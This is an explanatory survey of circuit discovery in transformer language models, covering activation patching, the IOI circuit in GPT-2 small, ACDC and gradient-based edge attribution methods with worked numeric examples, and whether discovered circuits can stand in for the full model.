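# Circuit discovery in transformer language models, and circuits as cheap substitutes for the full model

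## Circuits in a transformer: the basic ideas

A circuit is a small part of a language model's computation that accounts for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers look for circuits as part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out from a neural network's internals how it produces its outputs. Most of them want circuits as explanations, but a circuit that reproduces a behaviour could also replace the full model for that behaviour, and a small enough circuit might do so with less computation. Whether this works depends on how people find circuits and what they count as reproducing a behaviour. Understanding both requires knowing the structure of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

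### The residual stream and the graph

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny compared with current ones but still the standard model to study in this field, the list has 768 entries. The model carries one vector for each position in the text through all its layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. All the processing happens in the model's components, which read from the stream by a linear projection, compute something, and add the result back.

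A transformer has two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from each position up to that point. The comparison gives each of those positions a weight, and the head "attends to" the positions with large weights. The head then uses the weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. MLP layers work on one position at a time, passing the stream's contents through a bank of neurons and adding the result to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

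Because every component adds to the stream, a head in layer 9 receives a sum with one term for the embedding and one for each earlier head and MLP layer. A researcher can change one term and leave the others alone. That licenses a drawing of the model as a graph, in which each component is a node and an edge runs from each node to every later one, including nodes many layers further on. (A normalising step before each read rescales the whole sum, so the terms are not perfectly independent.)

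GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer, which makes 156 nodes besides the input and the output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in the model. One gets this figure by counting the query, key and value inputs of each head separately, so that 31,320 edges lead into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the output. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that preserves a given behaviour when the researcher disables the rest. Some studies divide the model more finely, treating single neurons as nodes or counting a head separately at each position in the text.

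### A task and its pairs of prompts

A circuit can only be sought for a particular task, not for a model in general. A task has three parts: a set of clean prompts that elicit the behaviour, a corrupted version of each prompt that differs only in the information the behaviour depends on, and a metric that turns the model's output into one number.

The best-studied task is indirect object identification, or IOI. In the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", the natural next word is "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" gives the corrupted prompt, whose natural next word is "John". The metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In the *Exploratory Analysis Demo* for TransformerLens, a software library that many circuit researchers use, GPT-2 small scores +3.337 on the clean prompt and −3.202 on the corrupted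 one. The clean score means that the model gives "Mary" about 28 times the probability of "John".

Logit difference is a convenient measure because it equals the difference in log probability between the two names and is nearly linear in the final residual stream, so one can split it into contributions from each component. It also cancels out anything that raises both names equally, such as the components that detect that a name should come next. Nanda warns in *Attribution Patching* that a single pair can be misleading, because GPT-2 small has a fixed bias of about 1 logit towards "John", the more common word, over "Mary". Averaging over pairs with the roles exchanged removes this bias.

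A model's measured performance depends on the metric. On indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80%, based on whether the model gives the one expected token. A circuit that preserves the logit difference between the two names does not necessarily preserve this accuracy.

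The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much. Exchanging the names, as above, leaves a sentence that still has an indirect object. Hanna and colleagues instead change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which makes "John" and "Mary" roughly equally likely. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists half a dozen such corruptions of the same sentence, each of which isolates a different property: the names, their positions, or the fact that one of them occurs twice.

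### Activation patching, worked through

Once a task is chosen, the basic experiment is activation patching. An activation is the vector of numbers that a component produces on a particular run, and patching replaces it with the same component's activation from another run. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the method for non-experts, describes it as using two prompts and three passes through the model.

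For the pair above, the first pass runs the clean prompt and saves every activation. The second runs the corrupted prompt and gives the baseline of −3.202. The third runs the corrupted prompt again, except that at one chosen place, say the output of one head, the saved clean activation replaces the corrupted one. Everything downstream of that place then recomputes as usual. If the logit difference stays near −3.2, the patched activation made no difference to which name wins. If it climbs towards +3.3, that activation carried information sufficient to change the answer. To put all components on one scale, researchers divide the movement by the whole gap:

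(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The gap here is 6.54, so a patch that raised the logit difference to zero would score 0.49. The experimenter repeats the third pass for every component of interest.

The TransformerLens demo runs this on eight prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones. It first patches the whole residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only the position of the second name matters, and patching there restores nearly all of the clean behaviour. Around layers 7 and 8 the information moves to the last position, and from then on only that position matters. When heads are patched one at a time, a small group has a substantial effect. The MLP layers have little effect, apart from the first.

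The experiment finds only the parts of the model that respond to differences between the two prompts. It misses the parts that detect a sentence about giving, because both prompts contain one. The result also depends on the direction of copying. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that these tests can give different results. Suppose component C responds only if A and B are both right. Restoring A alone has no effect because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone is enough to restore the behaviour, and corrupting A alone has no effect.

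So patching one place at a time can miss parts that work together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies how much single patches miss in an idealised case where the connections between components are linear and the possible interactions are polynomials of degree three or less. Single patches cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of the space of possible interactions with two components, and 71.4% with five.

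### Three ways to remove a component

To test a circuit, researchers remove everything else in the model. A component has no natural "off" state, so they use one of three substitutes, all called ablation.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This is simple but arbitrary, because later components may rely on the activation's average value as a constant. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over a set of prompts, which removes what varies between the prompts and keeps what they share. Resample ablation uses the activation from another input, usually the corrupted prompt.

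Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer resampling in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that zeros and averages can push a model into internal states that no real text would produce. Hanna and colleagues also resample, but consider averages a reasonable alternative in practice. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

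### How Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues presented the IOI circuit in the Redwood Research study *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as the standard for tracing a circuit by hand.

The team worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. They devised path patching to isolate these direct effects, because changing a head in ordinary patching alters everything after it, which mixes the head's direct effect with its effects through later components. Path patching replaces one head's activation with its activation from a different prompt, holds all other heads at their original values, and records the resulting value at a chosen receiver, such as another head's query input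 or the final residual stream. A last run changes only that receiver to the recorded value, and the drop in logit difference measures the first head's influence along that route.

At each step they also examined what the newly found heads do, mostly by looking at where they attend. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes. In the sentence about John, Mary and the bag, these heads do the following.

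| Class of head | Number | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition by way of the word after the first "John", using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring the signal to the last position and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
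| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Move the name when the regular name movers are disabled |

Together, the heads find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

The evidence for the individual roles is uneven, and it is strongest for the name movers. On average they place 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. In a test of whether a head copies whatever name it attends to, all three succeeded in more than 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers were a surprise, and Wang and colleagues could only speculate that they hedge the model's predictions. Callum McDougall and colleagues later identified one of them, head 7 of layer 10, as a copy-suppression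 head, which lowers the score of a word that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) adopts this description.

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with outputs from sentences in which the subject and the indirect object were swapped, while the rest of the model still received the original prompt. The average logit difference between the right and wrong names went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favoured the right one. The heads' outputs carry information about both where the repeated name first appeared and which name it was. When the team separated the two, they found that most of the effect came from the position.

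When the team set every attention head outside the circuit to its average, the 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. They make up 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. Every MLP layer still ran in full, and the model could no longer do the task when the team knocked out all the MLP layers after the first. The 26 heads show how information about names moves through GPT-2 small, but they would not work as a model by themselves.

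Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria that researchers have used since. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the full model. It is complete if it contains every part the model uses for the task, so that knocking out the same parts in the circuit and the model has the same effect. It is minimal if every part in it is needed. Their circuit did well on faithfulness but failed the hardest tests of completeness.

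The count of 26 heads depends on Wang and colleagues' aim, which was to find every part that plays a role in the task, including backups that are normally idle. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) instead searched for the smallest set of heads that clears a threshold of 0.9 on its own measure. Three heads were enough in GPT-2 small, and two were enough in five copies of the model that differ from one another only in their random training seed. The smaller count may matter more to someone who wants a substitute for the full model that takes little compute.

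### What a gradient is

All the experiments so far change something and measure what happens. A gradient predicts the result of a small change without making it. Take any single number computed from the model's output and call it the loss *L*; the logit difference with its sign reversed will do. The gradient of *L* with respect to a vector *x* lists, for each entry of *x*, how fast *L* rises as that entry rises. For a small change *d*,

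*L*(*x* + *d*) ≈ *L*(*x*) + *g* · *d*

where *g* is the gradient at *x*, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. If *g* is (0.5, −2), raising the second entry by 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.2. The gradient has a direction, which points to where the loss climbs fastest, and a size, which gives the steepness of the climb.

In a language model, the vector *x* can be the weights, which are the numbers set in training. Training and fine-tuning adjust them in many small steps against the gradient. The vector can also be the activations on one prompt, with the weights held fixed, and the gradient then estimates the effect of patching them. Nanda uses this to approximate every possible patch with two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas activation patching needs a separate run for each patch.

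One can also compute gradients for the input. Tokens are discrete, so one differentiates with respect to their embeddings instead. These gradients help to score how much each word contributed to an answer. They also guide searches for an input that produces a chosen output, including the adversarial prompts that attackers use to make a model misbehave. One backward pass can compute all three kinds of gradient, and it takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

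### A mask or a smaller network

The word "circuit" refers to two kinds of object that behave very differently as substitutes for the full model. The first is a mask on the full model, which Hanna and colleagues define by what each node receives. Let *z* be an earlier node's output in the current run and *z′* its output on the corrupted prompt. The receiving node gets *z* if the edge from that earlier node is in the circuit, and *z′* if it is not. Including every edge gives the ordinary model's run on the clean prompt, and including none gives its run on the corrupted prompt. All the original weights stay in memory, and the corrupted prompt needs a separate run. Conmy and colleagues say that speed was not their goal and that their techniques generally slow the model down.

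The second object is a smaller network, made by deleting the components outside the circuit. The toolkit by Seth and colleagues can prune a model according to a discovered circuit and export the result as an ordinary model file. Only this kind of circuit can save computation. It may no longer behave like the mask it came from, because the deleted components' activations are missing unless someone stores averages in their place.

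Either object can resemble the full model in three respects. The first is its outputs. Given the same prompts, it produces about the same logit difference or, for a closer match, the same probabilities for every token. Wang and colleagues' 87% measures this kind of resemblance.

A substitute circuit can also respond to interventions as the full model does. In the full model, replacing the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with their outputs on role-swapped sentences flips the answer. A substitute that kept the name movers but chose between the names in some other way could match the full model on every ordinary input and still respond differently to this intervention.

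A circuit can also have the same gradients as the full model. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses this in adversarial training, which makes a model harder to mislead by searching, at every step, for a change to the input that misleads it. This search takes a lot of computation. The paper runs it on a copy of the language model Pythia-1.4B with a quarter of the MLP neurons removed, which cuts the computation to 0.804 of the original amount. The search uses the copy's gradients rather than its answers, so it works as long as those gradients point towards changes that also mislead the full model. The full model trained this way resisted attacks somewhat less well, with the attack success rate rising from 0.26 to 0.33. With heavier pruning, the search directions became distorted and stopped transferring to the full model.

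## Scoring connections one at a time

Wang and colleagues used judgement to decide what to patch next, and few people could repeat that work for every behaviour of every model. Automatic methods instead score each edge and keep those with high scores. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) scores each edge by running a patching experiment on it. Most later methods estimate the result of that experiment from gradients. This takes far less compute, but the estimate can be badly wrong where a gradient is zero.

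### ACDC

ACDC starts with the whole model as its circuit and removes as many edges as it can. It removes an edge by replacing the activation the edge carries with the one from the corrupted prompt.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save every activation.
2. Start at the output node and take the edges that lead into it one at a time, beginning with those from the latest layers.
3. Remove the edge, keep all earlier removals in place, and run the clean prompts.
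4. If the output moves away from the full model's by less than a threshold, τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. After the last edge into a node, go to the next node towards the input and repeat.

To measure how far the output has moved, ACDC uses the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to every possible next token. It is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all tokens, where *p* is the full model's probability and *q* the circuit's, and it is zero only if the two agree everywhere. The removal test is

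KL(full model, circuit without the edge) − KL(full model, circuit so far) < τ

Suppose τ is 0.01 and the current circuit has a divergence of 0.20. An edge would be removed if this raised the divergence only to 0.205, but kept if removing it raised the divergence to 0.23.

The threshold limits the damage from each removal, but not the total damage. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran ACDC on Pythia-1.4B with a threshold of about 0.0006. ACDC cut the graph from 80,581 edges to 2,097, and the final divergence was 0.50, nearly 800 times the threshold. A user therefore can't infer a circuit's quality from the threshold, and has to try several values and measure the results.

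Working backwards from the output helps ACDC because, by the time it reaches an early node, it has already settled which routes lead from there to the output. But it never reconsiders a removal, so the order in which it tests edges matters. If two edges carry the same information, ACDC can remove the first one it tests but must then keep the second. Conmy and colleagues report one task on which the order changed their results.

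The main drawback is the amount of computation. Each test takes a forward pass over the prompts, so testing the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small can take more than 32,000 passes. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) counts 2,235,025 edges in GPT-2 XL, about 69 times as many, and each pass also takes more computation because the model has about 13 times the parameters. Some tests are unnecessary, because once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing that enters it can affect the output. This may be why small circuits take less time to find. One of Conmy and colleagues' runs on IOI, with a coarser graph that did not separate queries, keys and values, took eight minutes on an A100 GPU. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

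Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC in 2023 on behaviours that people had already traced by hand. One was the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small should continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had found that some of the model's attention heads pick up the first year and that late MLP layers then raise the scores of later years. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the hand-traced circuit and covered all five of its component types, but ACDC left out about three quarters of the 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit.

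ACDC found nine heads on IOI with τ set to 0.0575, all of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed. It missed the negative name mover heads, which lower the correct name's score. With τ set to 0.004, it kept 443 edges and found these heads, along with several that Wang and colleagues had not listed.

Results also depended heavily on the measure used in the removal test. When Conmy and colleagues replaced KL divergence with logit difference, ACDC did not find the negative name movers at any threshold, because removing these heads raises the logit difference and the test counts any rise as an improvement. Some small circuits that the team found by optimising logit difference scored above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model, so these circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour.

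The team summarised agreement with the hand-traced circuits across all thresholds as an AUC (area under the curve), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 0.869 on IOI and 0.853 on Greater-Than with KL divergence, but only 0.589 and 0.461 with each task's own metric. The 68-edge Greater-Than circuit was a good result, but it came from a run with the task's own metric, which did poorly overall.

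### One gradient for every edge

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Hanna and colleagues credit to Nanda, estimates all of these experiments at once. Take an edge from node *u* to node *v*. Let *z* be the output of *u* on the clean prompt and *z′* its output on the corrupted one. The input of *v* is a sum in which *z* is one term, so patching the edge changes that input by *z′* − *z*. A first-order Taylor estimate multiplies this change by the slope of the loss:

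score(*u* → *v*) = (*z′* − *z*) · ∇*ᵥL*

Here ∇*ᵥL* is the gradient of the loss *L* with respect to the input of *v*, computed on the clean prompt. The loss is the negative of the task's metric, so a positive score means patching the edge should harm performance.

Suppose that *z* is (1, 2), *z′* is (0, 2.5) and the gradient is (−0.5, 0.2). The change is (−1, 0.5), so the score is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. If the metric is the logit difference, EAP predicts that patching this edge will lower it by 0.6.

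The formula needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives *z′* for every node, and the one on the clean prompt gives *z*. The backward pass from the loss gives the gradient at every node's input. GPT-2 small has 157 outputs to compare, from the embedding, the heads and the MLP layers, and 445 inputs at which to take a gradient, because each head has three. An edge's score is the product of the difference in one output between the two prompts and the gradient at one input, so scoring the edges requires no further runs of the model. A larger model needs more computation per pass and many more products, but still only three passes.

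EAP gains this speed by estimating the whole change from the slope at one point, which can be inaccurate. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a test by Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy in which EAP's scores explained only about 27% of the variance in the true patching effects on a task of completing a Python function's documentation. Syed, Rager and Conmy nevertheless found that EAP matched hand-traced circuits better than ACDC did. Choosing edges only requires ranking them in roughly the right order.

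EAP also can't use the KL divergence that worked best for ACDC. On the clean prompt, the intact model's output is compared with itself, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. The gradient at a minimum is also zero, so every edge would get a score of zero.

### A metric that has levelled off

The same failure can affect single edges under any metric. Suppose one edge carries a number *a*, and the metric is min(*a*, 1), which rises with *a* up to 1 and then stays flat. Let *a* be 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

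Patching the edge lowers the metric by 1, from min(3, 1) = 1 to min(0, 1) = 0. The result depends entirely on this edge. But the metric is flat at *a* = 3, so the gradient is 0, EAP's score is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0, and EAP would discard the edge.

One remedy is to average the slope over the whole path from 0 to 3. The slope is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying that by the distance of 3 gives 1, the true effect. Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues developed this method, called integrated gradients, in 2017 to measure how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output.

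In practice, one samples the slope at a few points. With five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3), only the first is on the rising part, so the estimate is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6. Ten points give 0.9. With two points, 1.5 and 3, both are on the flat part, so the estimate is 0 again.

### EAP-IG

Hanna and colleagues combined integrated gradients with EAP and called the result EAP-IG. Their formula keeps the difference in the output of *u* and replaces the single gradient with an average:

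score(*u* → *v*) = (*z′* − *z*) · (1/*m*) Σ ∇*ᵥL*(*e′* + (*k*/*m*)(*e* − *e′*)), summed over *k* = 1, …, *m*

Here *e* and *e′* are the token embeddings of the whole clean and corrupted prompts. EAP-IG blends the two prompts at the model's input and does not blend the outputs of *u* directly. On IOI, the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Sally", so only that token's embedding changes, moving in steps from "Sally" to "John". The full model runs on each blend, though no real text could produce it, and a backward pass gives the gradients for all edges at once.

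This choice limits the computation required, but the average is still an estimate. The model recomputes everything between the embeddings and *v* for each blend, and those values need not change at a steady rate. In the example above, the path average was exactly right because *a* rose evenly from 0 to 3. If *a* were instead 3*t*², where *t* is the fraction of the way from the corrupted to the clean prompt, the metric would rise for the first 58% of the path and the score would be 1.73. The edge would no longer look useless, but the score would overstate its effect.

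Samuel Marks and colleagues, in their work on circuits of learned features, interpolate the output of *u* itself. Interpolating all nodes at once would disturb the nodes after them, so the method repeats its *m* passes for each successive block of the network, and the compute it needs grows with the model's depth. Hanna and colleagues found that it worked about as well as their own method, EAP-IG. They also tried a much simpler rule, which averages the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts. EAP-IG beat this rule on only one task of six, so most of the benefit may come from taking the gradient at more than one point, wherever the points lie.

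EAP-IG works with only a few steps. With *m* = 1, it is the same as EAP. Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit on Greater-Than, but three or more gave good circuits on all three tasks tested. Hanna and colleagues used five, which makes the method about five times slower than EAP. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as its loss, because the model's output on a blended prompt differs from its output on the clean one.

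### How the estimates compare with real patching

Hanna and colleagues then scored every edge of GPT-2 small on six tasks with EAP, EAP-IG and activation patching. Activation patching has no approximation error, so its results show how well the other two could do if their estimates were perfect.

To turn scores into a circuit, the team started at the output and repeatedly added the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit. Taking the top *n* edges gave less faithful circuits, because it often selected edges with no connection to the input or the output. The team measured faithfulness on the scale used for activation patching, where 0 is the model's performance on corrupted inputs and 1 is its performance on clean inputs.

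| Task | Example | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "…John gave a bottle of milk to" → "Mary" | Activation patching soon passes 0.8; EAP and EAP-IG level off at 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" → "she" | Activation patching leads up to 500 edges; EAP and EAP-IG still pass 0.8 |
| Greater-Than | "…from the year 1741 to the year 17" → 42 or more | EAP-IG is about 0.1 above EAP in small circuits |
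| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania" | EAP-IG is at least 0.2 above EAP at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | EAP's circuits fail completely below 1,000 edges; EAP-IG's do not |
| Category of a word | "diamonds, and other" → "gems" | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence reaches 1 and EAP about half |

EAP failed on subject–verb agreement largely because it did not give a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which every other method scored highly. Many of the heads EAP selected had no input from the rest of the circuit. The team deletes such heads before testing, which left the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty.

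The evidence that EAP-IG estimates patching effects more accurately than EAP is mixed. Its scores correlate better with the true effects, at above 0.8 on every task, but its errors are not consistently smaller. EAP also ranks the full list of edges more accurately. EAP-IG's ranking is better only among the top 50 or so edges, but those seem to determine whether a circuit works.

Knowing the exact effect of each edge on its own is not always enough to build the best-performing circuit. On the word-category task, circuits built from actual patching effects performed worse than those built using EAP-IG with KL divergence. Hanna and colleagues warn that EAP-IG may have done well there by leaving out heads that hurt performance, which would make its circuit a less accurate picture of the model.

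The experiments also cast doubt on agreement with hand-traced circuits as a measure of success. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than scored 0.51. A high AUC, like those Conmy and colleagues report for ACDC, is therefore weak evidence that the circuit could stand in for the model.

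### Changing the path, or avoiding gradients

Zhang and colleagues argue that EAP-IG still wastes many of its samples by taking them along a straight path. For one edge on IOI, they found that gradients were close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path, so only the middle contributed much to the score. Their method, EAP-GP, uses a path that depends on the model.

EAP-GP starts from the clean activation of *u*. At each step it compares the model's current output with its output under the corrupted activation, finds the direction in which changing the activation would bring the two outputs together fastest, and moves the activation a fixed distance in that direction. It normally takes five steps. The score is again the difference in activations times the average gradient, but the gradient is now averaged over the points along this path.

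The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for circuits that keep 2.5% of GPT-2 small's edges, with times on an A40 GPU.

| Method | Faithfulness on IOI | Time | Faithfulness on Greater-Than | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

The gain on IOI is large, and four minutes is still short compared with ACDC's longer runs. There was little room for improvement on Greater-Than.

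The reasoning behind the method is less convincing than its results. EAP-GP uses gradients to leave flat regions, but a perfectly flat region has no gradient to follow. In the example with min(*a*, 1), it could not take its first step from *a* = 3. Real models are rarely so flat, and because the step length is fixed, even a tiny gradient produces a full step. But the update rule doesn't ensure that the path reaches the corrupted activation, so the average lacks the clear meaning it has in integrated gradients. Zhang and colleagues also found that using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse, which they attribute to unstable gradient directions near the end of the path.

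*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents CD-T, a method that does not use gradients. CD-T splits a head's output into the head's average output, called the "irrelevant" part, and the deviation from that average, called the "relevant" part. It carries both parts forward through the network by fixed rules and measures how much of the relevant part reaches a later head or the output. The heads that contribute most become the next targets, and the search continues towards the input. CD-T scores heads, optionally at single positions in the text, but not edges.

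The two parts always add up to the true activation, so in that sense nothing is approximated, but the rules for dividing it are partly a convention. Attention multiplies queries by keys, which mixes the two parts. If a query and a key are each 3, of which 2 is relevant, CD-T counts 2 × 2 = 4 of their product, 9, as relevant. But removing the relevant parts would leave 1 × 1 = 1, a drop of 8. CD-T's scores therefore measure something different from the effect of patching.

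On IOI, Greater-Than and the Python task, CD-T recovered the hand-traced circuits with an average AUC of 0.97. It took seconds, while ACDC often took hours. EAP was about as fast as CD-T but matched the hand-traced circuits slightly less well on two of the three tasks. CD-T was especially good at finding negative and backup heads, because its score ignores whether a contribution helps or hurts. Hsu and colleagues did not include EAP-IG in the comparison. In their faithfulness tests, CD-T needed fewer heads than EAP to match the full model's performance, but hand-traced circuits did better than either at the same size.

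### ACDC and EAP-IG at the same size

Bayat Makou and colleagues found a case in which ACDC, though much slower, did far better than the gradient methods. They tested five Pythia models on a task called literal sequence copying. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. In the corrupted prompt, other random words replace the repeated five.

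They ran ACDC first and counted the edges in each circuit. They then computed EAP-IG scores with ten steps and kept the same number of highest-scoring edges. The table gives the share of prompts on which each circuit's top prediction was the target, averaged over several sets of prompts.

| Model | Full model | ACDC | EAP-IG, same size | Size at which EAP-IG keeps half the full model's accuracy |
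|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 49% | 42% | 24% | 1.5 times ACDC's |
| Pythia-160M | 96% | 92% | 15% | 2 times |
| Pythia-410M | 99% | 96% | 9% | 3 times |
| Pythia-1B | 99% | 93% | 6% | 3 times |
| Pythia-1.4B | 98% | 88% | 2% | 5 times |

In the four models with at least 160M parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's recovered 2–15%. EAP-IG reached 15% on the 160M model and stayed below 10% on the larger ones. For someone who wants a small substitute for a model, this difference matters more than search time, because the search runs only once. ACDC's searches took between 80 seconds and 3.5 hours.

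There are two reasons to expect a smaller gap elsewhere. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the top-scoring edges without checking that they connected, a procedure Hanna and colleagues had rejected, so some of EAP-IG's loss may come from how the edges were selected rather than from their scores. The circuit size also favoured ACDC. The team chose ACDC's thresholds partly so that its circuits would keep at least 80% of the model's accuracy, then gave EAP-IG the same number of edges.

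The measure was also strict, because it counted a circuit as right only if the circuit ranked the target above some 50,000 other tokens. With logit difference, a circuit gets partial credit for shifting the output from one answer towards another. Bayat Makou and colleagues themselves note that EAP-IG performs best on average on MIB, a 2025 benchmark for circuit discovery covering several tasks and models.

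The result may still point to a weakness in scoring each edge with the rest of the model intact. If several heads copy the same word, removing any one of them changes little, so they can all get low scores and be dropped together. ACDC would remove some of them and keep the rest once removing another did harm. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test whether this explains the gap.

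## Selecting connections together

An edge's score measures the effect of removing that edge alone. But a circuit keeps a few edges and removes thousands at once, so the scores are a good guide only if each edge's effect stays about the same when other edges are missing. This assumption fails when components back each other up or work only in combination. Several methods therefore choose a circuit's edges together, by adjusting all of them at once and measuring how well the resulting circuit works.

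### OR and AND

Suppose two edges carry the numbers *a* and *b*, both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric is max(*a*, *b*). Patching either edge alone leaves the metric at 1, so each appears to have no effect. Patching both reduces it to 0. A method that ranks edges by their separate effects would therefore discard both and lose the behaviour.

ACDC's greedy search only partly avoids this. When two edges carry the same information, it removes the first one it tests and keeps the second, so only one of the two branches stays in the circuit. The circuit is faithful because one branch is enough to produce the output, but it is incomplete because the full model still produces the same output through the other branch when that one is removed.

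If the metric is min(*a*, *b*) instead, patching either edge lowers it from 1 to 0, so any method that removes edges one at a time finds both.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls these two cases OR and AND gates, and adds an ADDER gate for edges that contribute independently, as in *a* + *b*. As in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy case, the direction of patching determines which gates a search can find. With two edges, corrupting one in the clean run and restoring one in the corrupted run both leave one number at 1 and the other at 0, but the first result is compared with the clean run and the second with the corrupted run.

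| Metric | Value with one edge clean and one corrupted | Change from the clean run | Change from the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(*a*, *b*), OR | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| min(*a*, *b*), AND | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *a* + *b*, ADDER | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues propose searching in both directions and combining the results. They label an edge AND if only corrupting finds it, OR if only restoring finds it, and ADDER if both do. The labels are reliable only if the two searches return circuits of about the same size, because otherwise many ADDER edges are mislabeled. In the IOI circuit, the OR gates mostly joined heads of the same class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The AND gates joined heads of different classes, such as a previous token head and a duplicate token head that an induction head needed input from. Removing the combined circuits from GPT-2 small did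 more damage than removing ordinary circuits of the same size, which suggests that the combined circuits contained more of the redundant branches.

Gradient methods can also miss edges that feed an OR gate. In their toy model, Chen and colleagues use a capped sum, min(*a* + *b*, 1), which gives the same outputs as max(*a*, *b*) here. On the clean prompt the sum is 2, where the function is flat, so EAP gives both edges a score of 0. EAP-IG moves both numbers from 0 to 1 together. The metric rises for the first half of the path, so each edge gets a score of about 0.5. But with ten redundant edges, the metric would stop rising after a tenth of the path. Five evenly spaced samples would all miss the rise, and all ten edges would score 0. This may partly explain why EAP-IG's circuits did so badly on the copying task.

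### Backup heads and self-repair

The backup name movers in the IOI circuit take over when the regular name movers stop working. This is an example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for the loss of an earlier one. Thomas McGrath and colleagues named self-repair the Hydra effect in 2023.

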